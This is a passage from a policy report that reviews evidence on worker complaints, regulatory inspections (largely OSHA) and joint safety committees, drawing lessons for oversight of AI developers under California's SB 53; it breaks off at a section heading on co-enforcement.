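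Raffler and colleagues argue that the effects of such campaigns depend on how bad health conditions are at the start, which can change over time within a country. This could explain why the two trials had different results, since people have more to demand, and staff have more to fix, where services are very poor. A large effect is also more likely to arise by chance in a trial of 50 communities than in one of 376. The larger trial is the better guide to what a new programme of this kind would achieve, though it does not prove that the first result was wrong.

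### Why some interventions worked

Someone with power usually had a reason to respond in the cases where outsiders' efforts made a clear difference. Bangladeshi factories could lose 29 customers, and Chinese officials feared for their careers. The second Ugandan programme and most of the Indonesian meetings instead relied on villagers to apply the pressure themselves. The first Ugandan trial doesn't fit this pattern, and the interventions differed in too many other ways for the comparison to show whether such incentives explain the results. No trial kept the complaint the same and varied only the recipient's power.

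The Chinese trial comes closest, and it suggests that a formal duty to respond is not enough. The two bureaux the researchers visited had internal rules requiring staff to address nearly every complaint from citizens, public or private. Private complaints still achieved less than half as much as public ones. SB 53 imposes no such duty for incident reports from the public. On this evidence, requiring California's Office of Emergency Services to review these reports would help little unless somebody also noticed when the office failed to act.

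An employee's report about a weakened safeguard would often have to stay confidential, because the details could help an attacker or identify the employee. It would then resemble a private complaint, which was less effective than a public one in China. To compensate, the regulator could publish its record of handling complaints rather than the reports themselves, such as how many it received, how many it investigated and how quickly. None of the trials tested this. They also didn't test the full version of tripartism that Ayres and Braithwaite propose, in which workers or citizens can bring cases themselves.

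The cost of compliance also mattered. Almost all the large Chinese polluters that the researchers visited with inspectors already had the equipment they needed to comply and had sometimes switched it off to save energy, so complying meant switching it back on. The Bangladeshi committees improved everyday precautions but did not speed up expensive building work. Similar pressure might be enough to make an AI developer restore an old classifier or trim a list of exempt users, since both are fairly cheap. Delaying a major release would cost far more, and none of the trials shows outsiders persuading a firm to accept a loss that large.

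## Statistical studies of complaints and inspections

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces workplace safety standards in the United States and has relied on workers' complaints for about half a century. It needs them because it can visit few workplaces. *Complaint-Driven Enforcement of Labor Regulations* (Grittner and Johnson, 2020) reports that OSHA inspected less than 1% of the eight million workplaces it regulated in 2016. The union federation AFL-CIO estimated that inspectors in California would take more than 200 years to reach every job site in the state, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025).

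OSHA's records cover far more workplaces than the field experiments did, but few of the studies that use them had random assignment.

### From complaint to inspection

OSHA's *Field Operations Manual* divides complaints into formal and non-formal. A formal complaint must be in writing, be signed by a current employee or an employee representative, and state that a violation or an imminent danger exposes employees to harm. The representative can be a union, a lawyer, a relative, a member of the clergy or a non-profit group, but the employee should normally have requested or approved the complaint. Phone calls, unsigned letters and complaints from former employees are non-formal.

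OSHA normally inspects a workplace if a formal complaint gives reasonable grounds to suspect a violation, and for serious hazards it aims to start within five working days. If it decides not to inspect, it must explain why in writing, and the complainant can ask for a review. A non-formal complaint can also lead to an inspection, for instance if it alleges a serious hazard or the employer has repeatedly committed violations.

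Otherwise OSHA opens an inquiry by phoning the employer and sending a letter that describes the alleged hazard. The employer investigates its own workplace and has about five working days to reply with evidence, such as photographs or measurements. OSHA also asks the employer to post the letter where employees can read it and to give a copy to any union or safety committee. The complainant hears what the employer said and can dispute it. If a current employee disputes it in a signed letter, the complaint becomes formal. If the employer doesn't reply, or replies inadequately, OSHA schedules an inspection.

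*OSHA's Complaint Response Policies* (2004), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes the scandal that led to this system. In 1975 about 70 workers at a Virginia company turned out to have high blood levels of Kepone, a pesticide linked to cancer and liver damage. A former employee had already complained to OSHA, which gave the complaint low priority and did not inspect. After the scandal OSHA began to inspect almost every complaint and soon had an overwhelming backlog. In 1996 it started to handle less serious complaints by phone and fax. By 2000–2002 it handled about two-thirds of complaints this way, which took an average of 1.4 hours of staff time per complaint, compared with 29.7 hours for an inspection.

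An inquiry works well when a photograph can show that the employer has put the guard back on a machine. It would work less well for the weakened classifier described earlier, because the developer would choose which test results to send. OSHA withholds the complainant's name on request, but the letter would still alert a small team's managers that someone had complained.

### Whether inspections reduce injuries

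Complaints that lead to inspections protect workers only if the inspections make workplaces safer. Comparing injury rates at inspected and uninspected workplaces can't show whether inspections do this, because OSHA concentrates its inspections on dangerous workplaces, which have more injuries to begin with.

Researchers could avoid this problem in California, where the state safety agency chose some workplaces in high-injury industries for inspection at random instead of only following up complaints (Claims Journal, 2012). Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Injury rates fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, with a plausible range of 2% to 18%. The cost of injuries fell by 26%,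 and the study found no sign of harm to jobs, sales or the firms' survival. A Department of Labor review of the evidence rated the study above others on the subject, partly because it used workers' compensation records, which may capture injuries better than firms' own survey answers.

In *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, Li and Singleton (2019) found another source of near-random variation in a federal programme called Site-Specific Targeting. From 1999 OSHA collected injury rates from employers and put every workplace above a certain rate on a priority list. In one year the cutoff was 15 cases per 100 full-time workers, counting only injuries and illnesses that led to days off, restricted duties or a transfer. Workplaces just above and just below the cutoff were similar, but those above it were far more likely to be scheduled for inspection. If workplaces just above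 the cutoff later have markedly fewer injuries than those just below it, inspections are the likely reason.

In the 2017 version of Li and Singleton's paper, crossing the cutoff raised the chance of an inspection under the programme by 22.7 percentage points. Li and Singleton divided the drop in injuries at the cutoff by this increase and estimated that an inspection reduced cases by 1.79 per 100 full-time workers, or about 20%. The effect appeared only in the calendar year after the inspection cycle and mainly in manufacturing. The estimate applies only to workplaces near the cutoff, and the effect was small and statistically insignificant in the 2007 data alone.

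Many local offices in the same programme had more workplaces on their lists than they could visit, so they chose some at random. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, covers 13,251 workplaces from 2001 to 2010. Over four years, the selected workplaces had 3% fewer injuries involving days off work than those not selected. If inspections had no effect, a difference that large would still arise about 7% of the time. For workplaces that inspectors actually visited, the estimated reduction was 4%, or 0.8 injuries per inspection.

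The same researchers later found a larger effect. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) reports that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years, a reduction of 9%. The longer period explains part of the difference. Another part probably comes from adjusting for OSHA's inspections of about a quarter of the comparison workplaces within the next three years. An advantage of the 3% result is that the researchers chose their method before seeing the results. Both figures are well below the 25% lower injury risk reported in *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections* (Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues, 2026), which pooled studies from several countries. Most of those studies were not randomised, so the lotteries are a better guide, and they suggest a modest benefit.

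Inspections may reduce injuries more when they result in penalties. Haviland, Burns and colleagues (2012), in *A new estimate of the impact of OSHA inspections*, studied Pennsylvania manufacturers from 1998 to 2005. Inspections with penalties reduced injuries by 19–24% a year for two years, while those without had no such effect. *Do OSHA Inspections Reduce Injuries?* reports the same pattern in data on 6,842 large plants from 1979 to 1985, with injuries falling 22% after inspections with penalties. Neither result proves that the fines caused the improvement, because inspectors penalise plants where they find violations, and those plants have more to put right. Some may also have had an unusually bad year, after which injuries would have fallen anyway.

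The California study, the cutoff study and the federal lottery all concern programmed inspections, which the agency schedules itself. Much less is known about inspections that follow a complaint, because nobody can assign complaints at random. The systematic review *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* reports that Haviland and colleagues analysed complaint inspections separately. SmartSign, a company that sells safety signs, summarises what appears to be the same study as showing no significant change in injuries after these inspections. This summary is weak evidence because it is second-hand and gives no figure. A smaller effect is plausible, though, because an inspector responding to a complaint needs probable cause to look beyond the hazards it describes, whereas a programmed inspection can cover more of the workplace.

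Indirect evidence is more encouraging. OSHA issues a press release when the penalty for a violation exceeds a set threshold. *The Effects of Regulators' Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025) compared counties that had one of 554 such releases with counties in the same state where a penalty fell below the threshold. After a release, complaints about nearby workplaces in the same industry rose by about 15%, inspections triggered by complaints by 14%, and violations and penalties by 21%. Injury rates fell over the next two years.

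The extra complaints evidently led inspectors to real violations, but they may not explain the fall in injuries, because a press release also warns nearby employers directly. The size of the fall is also unclear. Heese and Leonelli report 144 fewer injuries in total, but their printed calculation uses a reduction of 0.48%, which gives fewer than two. Reaching 144 would require a reduction of 48%, which seems too large an effect for a 15% rise in complaints.

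### Whether complaints point to the right places

GAO compared what inspectors found after complaints with what they found on planned visits to workplaces that OSHA targeted for high injury and illness rates. A "serious" violation is one with a substantial probability of causing injury or death. The last row of the table combines GAO's figures to show how much inspectors found relative to the time they spent.

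| | Complaint inspections | Planned inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections, 2000–2001 | 17,478 | 41,932 |
| Share that found a serious violation | 50% | 46% |
| Average hours per inspection, 2000–2002 | 29.7 | 18.1 |
| Inspections with a serious violation per 100 hours | 1.7 | 2.6 |

Complaints were therefore about as good a guide to serious violations as OSHA's own injury data. This doesn't test the prediction that complaints beat random selection, because the planned inspections were not random. The complaint figure also covers only complaints that had passed a screening, since it excludes the two-thirds that OSHA handled by phone. But inspectors found this many violations even though they could look only at the alleged hazard and anything else in plain sight. The longer hours are partly due to the number of health complaints, which require inspectors to take and test samples.

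A new AI regulator would have no equivalent of OSHA's injury data to help it choose which developers to inspect. Staff complaints could fill much of that gap if they were as informative as they are in factories. However, staff may find it harder to recognise a breach that has not yet hurt anyone than an unguarded machine.

Inspectors tended to find different hazards on complaint visits than on planned ones. Fall protection was the second most cited standard on planned visits but the 25th on complaint visits. Rules on personal protective equipment ranked 26th on planned visits and 6th on complaint visits. Some of this difference may reflect the industries each kind of inspection reached, but it fits the prediction that an agency relying only on complaints would miss certain violations. One OSHA inspector told GAO that employees might complain about too few toilets and not mention machinery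 that could seriously injure them. An engineer at an AI developer might likewise report that a capability test was late without knowing that it was badly designed.

Some complaints are wrong. Of 20 inspectors GAO asked, 13 reported "some or great" differences between what people alleged and what turned out to be true, often because the complainant did not know the standards. About half of the 52 officials in the wider sample had received complaints from people who were angry with their employer or had recently lost their jobs. Some also mentioned complaints from business rivals who had lost a contract and from unions seeking leverage in negotiations, but said these were infrequent. Even so, 34 of the 52 said almost all the complaints they saw deserved an inspection or inquiry.

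One state agency told GAO that it had halved the number of invalid complaints by making people sign a form with a prominent warning about the penalties for false statements. GAO wanted OSHA to do more to improve the quality of complaints, but the Labor Department feared that further steps would discourage people from using their rights. The department's caution seems right where violations are dangerous and complaints are scarce. A mistaken complaint that OSHA can settle by phone takes it an hour or two, but a hazard may remain for years if a worker is too frightened to report it.

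Across industries, GAO found that those with more injuries generally had more complaint inspections too. There were some large exceptions. Air transport had the highest injury rate in 2001, at 13.3 per 100 full-time workers, but metal fabrication, with a rate of 11.1, had about five times as many complaint inspections per worker. (OSHA attributed the low figure for air transport to its limited authority there.)

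Research on wages is less favourable. Grittner and Johnson cite 2005 work by Weil and Pyles on the mismatch already mentioned, in which violations explain very little of the variation in complaint rates. Complaints prompted 78% of the Wage and Hour Division's inspections in 2004, so the division was probably sending many of its investigators where workers were willing to complain rather than where employers broke the law most often.

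These findings can both be true, because GAO measured how often complaint inspections found violations, whereas Weil and Pyles examined how closely complaints tracked violations across the economy. GAO's measure leaves out workplaces where nobody complains.

### What keeps workers quiet

Losing a job is one of the worst forms of retaliation, so workers should complain more when being fired would hurt them less financially. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) tested this using large increases in unemployment benefits. After an increase, workers filed more safety complaints with the regulator, and violations and penalties also rose, so some of the extra complaints must have been about real hazards that workers had previously kept quiet about. The effect was concentrated in firms with poor employee relations and weak internal controls, where retaliation is more likely.

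Benefits that help a dismissed factory worker would replace little of an AI engineer's salary. The mechanism could still apply if a developer's staff had another assurance of income after dismissal, such as a legal defence fund or a guaranteed award of back pay.

Grittner and Johnson studied a different fear, that contact with any government agency might lead to deportation. In 2005, immigration agents in Goldsboro, North Carolina, posed as OSHA officials and called construction workers to a mandatory safety meeting, where they arrested those without legal status. Complaints to OSHA then dropped substantially at North Carolina workplaces with many Hispanic workers but stayed about the same at those with few.

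For a broader test, Grittner and Johnson used Secure Communities, a programme that spread across US counties between 2008 and 2013 and required local agencies to share arrested people's fingerprints with federal immigration authorities. Counties joined at different times, and the share of Hispanic workers varied by county and industry, so the researchers could compare changes in complaints where the programme should have had the most effect with changes where it should have had the least.

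Compared with a workforce with no Hispanic workers, complaints in an entirely Hispanic workforce fell by at least 18%, while serious injuries rose by 16% to 30% over the same period. Few workforces are at either extreme, so the effect on a typical workplace would be smaller. Inspectors also found more safety violations at workplaces with more Hispanic workers, which suggests that employers took less care once they expected fewer complaints. The study controlled for the severity of the recession and found no sign that a change in who was doing the work explained the rise in injuries. *When Labor Enforcement and Immigration Enforcement Collide* (Grittner and Johnson, 2021), a later version of the study, reaches the same conclusion.

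This is the clearest support for the prediction that fear can reduce complaints without reducing violations. Hazards grew here, whereas the number of breaches stayed the same in the theory section's invented example. The study also shows that complaints do more than direct inspectors, since the possibility of a complaint seems to deter some employers from neglecting safety.

Workers may also keep quiet because they expect nothing to come of speaking up. Heese and Leonelli cite a survey of almost 4,000 employees in which 59% thought their identity would become known even if they reported anonymously. About half thought regulators were unwilling or unable to act against companies. This may be why OSHA's press releases increased complaints. The increase came from releases that mentioned OSHA's whistleblower programme, and it was larger when a worker's complaint had started the case. It also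 depended on news coverage and disappeared after about six months, so a regulator would have to keep publicising its successes.

### Unions

Unions seem to remove much of the fear. In the 2020 version of Grittner and Johnson's study, immigration enforcement had no effect on complaints or injuries at unionised workplaces, which they attribute to unions' ability to help workers file complaints anonymously. Worksafe's *Immigration Enforcement Undermines Worker Health and Safety* (2025), a research summary by a Californian worker-safety group, more cautiously describes unionised workers as "largely shielded". Heese and Leonelli found that press releases increased complaints mainly in states with high union membership. Unionised workplaces and states differ from others in many ways, so neither comparison proves that unions caused the difference.

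Li and Singleton, by contrast, detected no significant difference in the effect of programmed inspections between workplaces with and without union activity. Together, these results suggest that unions do more to get complaints made than to change what inspections achieve. That conclusion is tentative because a real difference could have been too small for Li and Singleton to detect. If the law defined a representative as broadly as OSHA does, a lawyer or non-profit group could still file complaints for AI staff who have no union.

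### What happens to complaints inside the agency

Workers have some reason to doubt regulators. An accounting firm reviewed 100 OSHA cases from fiscal years 2019 and 2020 for the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *OSHA Needs to Better Address Complaints and Referrals for Increased Worker Safety* (2023). Seventy-six began with a complaint and the rest with a referral, for example from another agency. The auditors found evidence that OSHA had interviewed the complainant in only 38 of the 76 complaint cases. It interviewed each of those complainants only once, usually at the start. OSHA did not require interviews, and it argued that trained inspectors should decide whom to talk to.

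In 11 of 30 cases that did not lead to an inspection, the file did not adequately explain why. One complaint alleged that an employer had failed to provide protective equipment, and OSHA's letters telling the employer and the complainant of its decision were unsigned, so they may never have been sent. OSHA replied that 10 of the 11 cases were referrals or non-formal complaints, but its manual requires a written reason for those as well.

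OSHA also sometimes lacked timely proof that employers had fixed violations. In 41 of the inspections, the employer had violations to correct. Eight of those files held no proof of correction, and in seven more the proof arrived after the deadline. In February 2020 OSHA received a complaint about workers in a trench with no protection from a cave-in. It gave the employer until 8 April to fix the problem but had no proof of a repair until 2 July. As OSHA pointed out, the repair may have come earlier, but for almost three months after the deadline the agency could not show that the workers were safe.

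The auditors suggested that interviews might lead to more penalties. Inspectors issued citations or penalties in 41 of the 65 inspections with interviews and in none of the five without. This comparison provides almost no evidence, because OSHA could not find the files for three of those five. The sample also came from only three regions and was too small to give reliable national rates. It does show that these failures occurred, and they resemble problems that GAO had reported two decades earlier. In 2004, some OSHA offices treated an emailed complaint as a signed letter, which made an inspection more likely, while others treated it as a phone call. Five of OSHA's ten regions were not auditing all their offices annually, as required.

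A regulator that receives a few dozen AI complaints a year could avoid most of these faults with little extra work. Before closing a case, it could interview the complainant again and require evidence that the problem had been fixed. It could also record its reasons whenever it decided not to investigate.

### Section 11(c)

Section 11(c) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act bans retaliation against employees who complain to OSHA, talk to an inspector, report an injury or raise a safety concern with their employer. A worker who suffers retaliation can complain orally or in writing, and OSHA or a state agency investigates.

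The worker has only thirty days from the retaliation to complain. That is little time for someone who has just lost a job and may not know the law exists. The deadline also works badly for retaliation that builds up slowly, such as a series of worse assignments. Only the Secretary of Labor can sue under section 11(c), so if the investigators find in the worker's favour and the employer won't settle, the worker's protection depends on the priorities of the same department that may have neglected the original complaint.

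Grittner and Johnson call enforcement of the provision "infamously non-existent" and cite a 1990 government report in which OSHA's own inspectors doubted that it worked. In a statement published by Common Dreams (2010), the campaign group PEER complained that the whistleblower programme had no budget of its own. Regional managers decided how much to give it from a general enforcement budget. These criticisms are old, but the studies of fear suggest that the law still left many workers unwilling to take the risk.

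Even a well-funded investigator would have trouble proving an employer's motive. OSHA's *Know Your Rights* gives the example of a worker who reports a fire hazard and tells her employer she reported it. A few days later, the employer refuses her request to swap a shift. The evidence of retaliation is the timing and the employer's refusal of only her request.

Evidence of retaliation is sometimes much stronger. ISHN's *Worker reports serious injury, employer gets him arrested by ICE* describes text messages and about 14 phone calls between an employer and the police around the time of an injured worker's arrest. OSHA's investigators concluded that this was retaliation. An AI company that wanted to punish an engineer would be unlikely to leave such evidence, because it could move the engineer to another project or restrict access to a model and give an ordinary business or security reason for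 either.

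## Studies of joint safety committees

A worker who complains to a regulator risks retaliation that the law may not undo. On a joint safety committee, workers can raise the same hazard with managers at a regular meeting, as part of their role. Several governments require these committees or reward employers for having them, and researchers have compared injury rates at workplaces with and without them. The results conflict. Fair comparisons are hard, and committees range from quarterly discussion groups to bodies whose members can halt production.

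### Who sits on a committee and what they see

Ontario requires a joint committee at workplaces with 20 or more employees, according to CUPE 5167's *5167 Joint Health & Safety Committee Worker Rep Guide* (2025), a union handbook. Workers and management must each have at least one member who is specially trained and certified. The members' names and the minutes of their meetings should be on a noticeboard everyone can read. The State of Oregon's *2015 Oregon Revised Statutes* requires equal numbers of worker and management members. The worker members must be volunteers or elected by their colleagues, which makes it harder for managers to handpick them. The employer must pay them for their time and keep written records that the state can inspect.

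Having as many workers as managers on a safety committee doesn't guarantee workers equal control. Morse, Bracker and colleagues (2013), in *Characteristics of Effective Health and Safety Committees*, surveyed 380 committee members at 176 manufacturers in Connecticut, which requires a committee at workplaces with 25 or more employees. Workers outnumbered managers by about five to three, but 89% of the chairs were managers or supervisors, and a chair usually has a large say over what a meeting discusses. The average committee had about nine members and took up 1,167 hours of their time a year, worth about $40,500.

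The Connecticut committees got their information from members' own observations, walks around the site, accident investigations and injury data. Many could get expert help interpreting it, since 74% used their insurer as a safety consultant and 38% had a health and safety professional as a member. Members' training was mostly informal. In 77% of committees, members learned the role from one another, and only 16% used an outside consultant to train them. Members rated their training lower than any other aspect of the committee's work. Without training, a machine operator can still spot a missing guard but will probably have to rely on an expert or a manager to explain an air-quality test.

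### Advising, issuing a notice and stopping work

Most committees, including Britain's, can only advise. They recommend a repair, and the employer decides whether to make it. *The Relation between Arrangements for Health and Safety and Injury Rates* (Nichols, Walters and Tasiran, 2004) explains that in 1990 only unionised workplaces in Britain could demand a committee. Regulations in 1996 extended consultation to other workplaces, but they let employers consult employees individually instead of through representatives.

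Australian law gives stronger powers to elected health and safety representatives, who may also sit on a committee. WorkSafe Victoria's *Provisional improvement notices and direction to cease work* sets out the steps in that state. A representative who believes the employer is breaking safety law must first discuss it with the employer. If that fails, and the breach is continuing or likely to recur, the representative can issue a provisional improvement notice, a written demand to fix it. The employer can ignore a recommendation without penalty, but it must either comply with a notice or ask a government inspector to review it, which is why the notice is called provisional.

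If the threat is immediate and too serious to wait for the usual procedure, the representative can order work to stop, again after consulting the employer. According to Fair Work Mate's *Health and Safety Representative (HSR) Powers Checker*, the law in most other Australian states requires representatives to have training before they can use either power, and the employer has to pay for it. Individual workers also have the right to stop unsafe work.

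In Ontario, certified committee members can stop work, but usually only if a certified member from each side agrees, so management's member can block the stoppage. A guide by OPSEU, a union of public employees in the province, calls this a bilateral stoppage. A unilateral stoppage needs only one certified member and is meant for workplaces where the bilateral procedure has failed to protect workers or the employer has a poor safety record. At an AI developer, the equivalent powers would be to recommend that a team restore an old classifier, to order the team to restore it, and to halt a model's release until the team did so.

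### How a comparison can mislead

Researchers struggle to tell whether committees work because dangerous workplaces may be more likely to set them up, which creates selection bias. In an invented example, a dangerous factory has 20 injuries a year per 1,000 workers, and a safer one has 8. The dangerous factory sets up a committee, which prevents a quarter of its injuries and lowers its rate to 15. That is still almost twice the safer factory's rate, so a researcher who compared the two might conclude that committees cause injuries.

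Reporting bias can hide the improvement even when a study follows the dangerous factory over time. If real injuries fell from 20 to 15 after the committee started, but the share that workers reported rose from 50% to 80%, recorded injuries would rise from 10 to 12. Increased reporting may also explain the rise in recorded injuries in Boudreau's Bangladeshi trial.

Selection can also make committees look more effective than they are, since careful employers may be quicker to set one up or to run it well. In Connecticut, workplaces whose committees dealt with problems faster had lower injury rates. Quick repairs may have prevented accidents, but a workplace with few hazards also has fewer repairs to make. Morse and colleagues also found a strong link between more injuries and committees whose managers rated the workplace as much safer than the workers did. Those managers may not have been listening,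 or the accidents may have lowered the workers' opinion of the workplace. They call for studies that follow committees over time, because these explanations cannot be separated with a single survey.

### The British figures

For years the best-known evidence for committees came from Britain. In *Unions, Safety Committees and Workplace Injuries*, Reilly, Paci and Holl (1995) used a 1990 government survey of 432 private manufacturing workplaces that recorded injuries and how each workplace managed safety. They estimated that workplaces where management alone handled safety had more than twice as many injuries as those with a safety committee whose worker members all came from the union. British safety authorities repeated the finding in policy documents as "over 50% fewer injuries".

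Nichols and colleagues tried to reproduce the earlier estimates from the same survey. The table compares both sets, in injuries per 1,000 employees, for workplaces where management decided alone and for those with a committee that dealt only with safety.

| Who handles safety | Reilly and colleagues | Nichols and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Management alone | 10.6 | 5.1 |
| Committee, unions choose all worker members | 4.9 | 4.5 |
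| Committee, unions choose some | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| Committee, unions choose none | 5.7 | 4.1 |

In the second set, none of the differences between these committees and management alone was large enough to rule out chance. The two teams' samples were almost the same (436 and 432 workplaces). But the original model estimated separate effects for 42 variables, including 19 industries and 11 regions, and some categories contained only a handful of workplaces, so moving a few from one category to another could change the results. The original estimate for management alone should also have raised suspicion, since it was twice the manufacturing average (5.3).

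Nichols and colleagues then simplified the model by grouping all forms of joint arrangement together. In the 1990 data, workplaces with a joint arrangement had 2.9 injuries per 1,000 employees and those without had 3.4, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. In a 1998 survey, the gap was 0.7 on a base of 16.3, which could easily be due to chance.

Their last test allowed for injuries influencing whether a workplace has a union or a committee. The gap in the 1998 data then grew to 26 against 36, as one would expect if dangerous workplaces were more likely to have joint arrangements. However, the adjustment used average pay to help predict which workplaces had them. That is valid only if pay has no other connection with injuries, and better-paid jobs may be safer. Other analyses of the 1998 survey had mixed results, and one found more reported injuries and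 illnesses where there were unions and joint arrangements. Nichols and colleagues conclude only that employers should not leave safety to management alone, and their figures give fairly weak support even for that.

### Pennsylvania's discount

Since 1994, Pennsylvania has given employers with a certified safety committee a 5% discount on their workers' compensation premiums. To be certified, according to the Pennsylvania Department of Labor and Industry's *State-Certified Workplace Safety Committee Program*, a committee must have at least two employer and two employee representatives, meet monthly, have operated for six months and have trained every member. The discounts have saved employers more than $943 million.

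*The Pennsylvania Certified Safety Committee Program* (Liu, Burns and colleagues, 2008), a RAND study, tested whether the program made workplaces safer. The firms that joined tended to be larger, more dangerous and non-union, so comparing them directly with other firms would have been unfair. The study instead estimated each firm's probability of joining and compared changes in injury rates between participants and non-participants that had been about equally likely to join. Participants' injury rates fell no further than those of the non-participants.

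The state had also audited some of the committees, and among those firms, injury rates fell more where the committee followed the rules well than where it followed them badly. In the version published in 2010, Liu and colleagues report that firms that trained their committee members had fewer injuries afterwards, but that so many firms broke this and other rules that no overall benefit was detectable. Meetings with a prepared agenda were also associated with lower injury rates.

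Liu and colleagues think the programme probably prevents injuries where firms carry it out. That is plausible, but firms decided for themselves whether to comply. A company that trains its committee and prepares for meetings is probably careful about maintenance and supervision too, so the committee may be only part of the reason for fewer injuries. The Connecticut survey found no difference in injury rates between workplaces whose committees used outside training and those whose committees didn't.

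Recent insurance data also give little support for the discount. The Pennsylvania Compensation Rating Bureau's *Certified Safety Committee Program 2025 Analysis of Experience* (2026) covers policies from 2006 to 2022. For participants to have the same ratio of claims to premiums as other employers, insurers would have needed to charge them 2% more than the standard premium instead of 5% less. By 2022, the surcharge needed had risen to 4%.

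These figures compare participants with everyone else, so they cannot show what the same firms' claims would have been without a committee. Participants also differ from other employers in that most are large, which is why they pay about a fifth of the premiums while holding only 2–3% of eligible policies. The data do show that having a certificate poorly predicts which workplaces have low claims. Pennsylvania gave employers a discount for having a certified committee, and many took it without meeting the conditions, whereas the buyers in Bangladesh demanded evidence of what each committee did.

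### Making committees compulsory

Ontario began to require joint safety committees at the end of the 1970s under Bill 70. *The Effectiveness of Bill 70 and Joint Health and Safety Committees* (Lewchuk, Robb and Walters, 1996) uses firms' records of accidents that led to lost working time from 1976 to 1989. The new system significantly reduced these accidents where managers and workers both had some sympathy for running safety jointly, but the requirement seems to have had little effect where either side resisted.

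This fits Boudreau's finding that committees achieved more in factories whose managers already met regularly with workers. Firms with good relations may have been improving for other reasons, so the Ontario result isn't proof. But if the result is right, a legal requirement alone does least for the workers who most need it, those whose managers are least willing to listen.

Oregon's experience suggests that unions can make up for some of that unwillingness. The state made committees compulsory in 1991. Comparing the two years before the mandate with the two years after, safety enforcement became considerably stronger at unionised workplaces but barely changed at others. The committees therefore seem to have added to what unions already did, rather than giving non-union workers a substitute for a union. This is probably because a union can tell committee members when to call an inspector and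 defend them if the employer objects.

Oregon's committee requirement also came with 73 new positions at the state's safety agency, according to *Joint workplace safety and health committees*, Pompei's (1993) testimony to a federal commission. More inspectors would tend to increase enforcement everywhere, so they don't by themselves explain why unionised workplaces saw most of the increase. But the agency might have sent more of them to large workplaces, where unions are more common. The comparison also measures enforcement rather than injuries, which stronger enforcement may or may not have reduced.

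The Government of Canada's *Research summary* (2025), by contrast, found no evidence that committees in non-union workplaces were less effective at reducing injuries. It reports on a survey of 233 committee members in federally regulated industries, most of whom thought their committee was very effective. But the members were rating their own committees, and the Connecticut survey shows how far managers and workers on the same committee can disagree about safety. Oregon's inspection records are better evidence on the effect of unions.

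### The conditions for an effective committee

Because these results are so mixed, an average across all committees would be a poor guide to any particular one. Yassi, Lockhart and colleagues (2013) therefore carried out a "realist" review, *Effectiveness of joint health and safety committees*, to examine why an intervention works in some places and fails in others. Reviewers using this method look for patterns that connect a context, a mechanism and an outcome. For example, in a workplace with a strong union (the context), committee members might press for an expensive repair because they don't fear dismissal (the mechanism), and injuries might then fall (the outcome).

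The review covered 31 studies, and experts from Canadian governments, employers and unions helped to interpret them. Four conditions stood out:

- members had enough information, education and training;
- the committee had the right mix of people;
- senior management was committed to it;
- the committee had a clear and broad mandate, with the power to carry it out.

Yassi and colleagues particularly emphasized the mandate and the power behind it, which could come from legislation, a union or both. They found few evidence-based details on how to meet these conditions, such as how many hours of training members need or which decisions a committee should control.

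A realist review suits this question, but it cannot measure how many injuries a well-run committee prevents, and it has the selection and reporting problems of the studies it covers. Weak evidence is a problem well beyond committees. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Occupational safety and health interventions* (2025) examined 53 recent reviews of workplace safety interventions and found that the underlying studies were often poor and lacked objective measures. Yassi and colleagues asked for studies that directly test changes to committees, and Boudreau's trial is one of the few to do so.

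### Whether committees let management appear to act

Some trade unionists argue that an advisory committee can be worse than none. Egarian (1990), then a union representative in New Jersey, makes this case in *Joint Committees*. She accepts that committees are good at finding hazards and teaching people about them. But few can order a repair, and management often becomes less committed when it sees the price. Meanwhile, workers believe somebody is dealing with the problem and stop pressing for a solution by other means.

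Her main example is a union of 57,000 New York State employees, which negotiated a well-designed system in 1985. More than 200 local committees met quarterly, inspected workplaces and investigated accidents. The union and the state put 500 managers and 500 union members through a two-day course. Yet local managers passed the expensive problems to a state office that was reluctant to spend money, and the state spent less than a third of the $900,000 set aside for safety in the latest agreement. After five years the rate of injury and illness had risen to 15.3%, though better reporting could explain some of the increase.

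A committee in Massachusetts found that mechanics were breathing asbestos while repairing brakes. It organised training and wrote procedures, but its management members said there was no money for equipment. The mechanics then refused to work on brakes. Four months later, management installed enclosures in every garage, at a cost of more than $15,000, and bought hundreds of respirators.

WorkSafe New Zealand, the country's safety regulator, distinguishes "shallow" from deeper worker participation in a review of the research. In shallow participation, managers consult workers but keep every decision, while in the deeper kind workers can change how the work is done. Workers who have experienced shallow participation may not cooperate with a serious attempt later.

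Supporters of committees can reply that these committees failed because they were weak, and that training and real powers change the result. The Pennsylvania audits and Yassi's review both offer some support for this. New York's committees had the training but still could not get expensive problems fixed, which suggests that power matters more when a repair costs a lot. The Massachusetts mechanics got their equipment only by stopping work, which an Australian representative could have ordered. But this argument depends on a few cases that a critic of committees selected, and on a review that could not measure the size of any effect. None of the British, Pennsylvania, Ontario or Oregon comparisons separates workplaces where representatives could issue notices or stop work from those where they could only advise.

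Egarian also warns about regulators. The union that represented Ontario's inspectors told her that the province had sharply cut their number within a few years of Bill 70. Those who remained rarely ordered an employer to comply and instead referred disputes back to the committee, which had no authority to settle them. A government survey of 3,000 committees found very poor compliance with the law. Egarian adds that permanent disability claims more than doubled in the decade after the law, but that figure doesn't account for growth in the workforce or changes in who claimed. The firm-level records that Lewchuk and colleagues used are a better guide to injuries, and they show that some committees helped. But workers at firms that resisted still had a committee that management could ignore and an inspector who sent them back to it.

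## Case studies of enforcement shared with worker organisations

A worker whose safety committee fails to resolve a problem can still call an inspector, but the inspector may know little about the workplace and will soon move on to another one. Under co-enforcement, a union, worker center or legal charity works with the agency before, during and after the inspection. Most of the evidence comes from American campaigns against unpaid wages. Researchers have described these partnerships in detail, but mostly the ones that lasted.

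### What the organisation does

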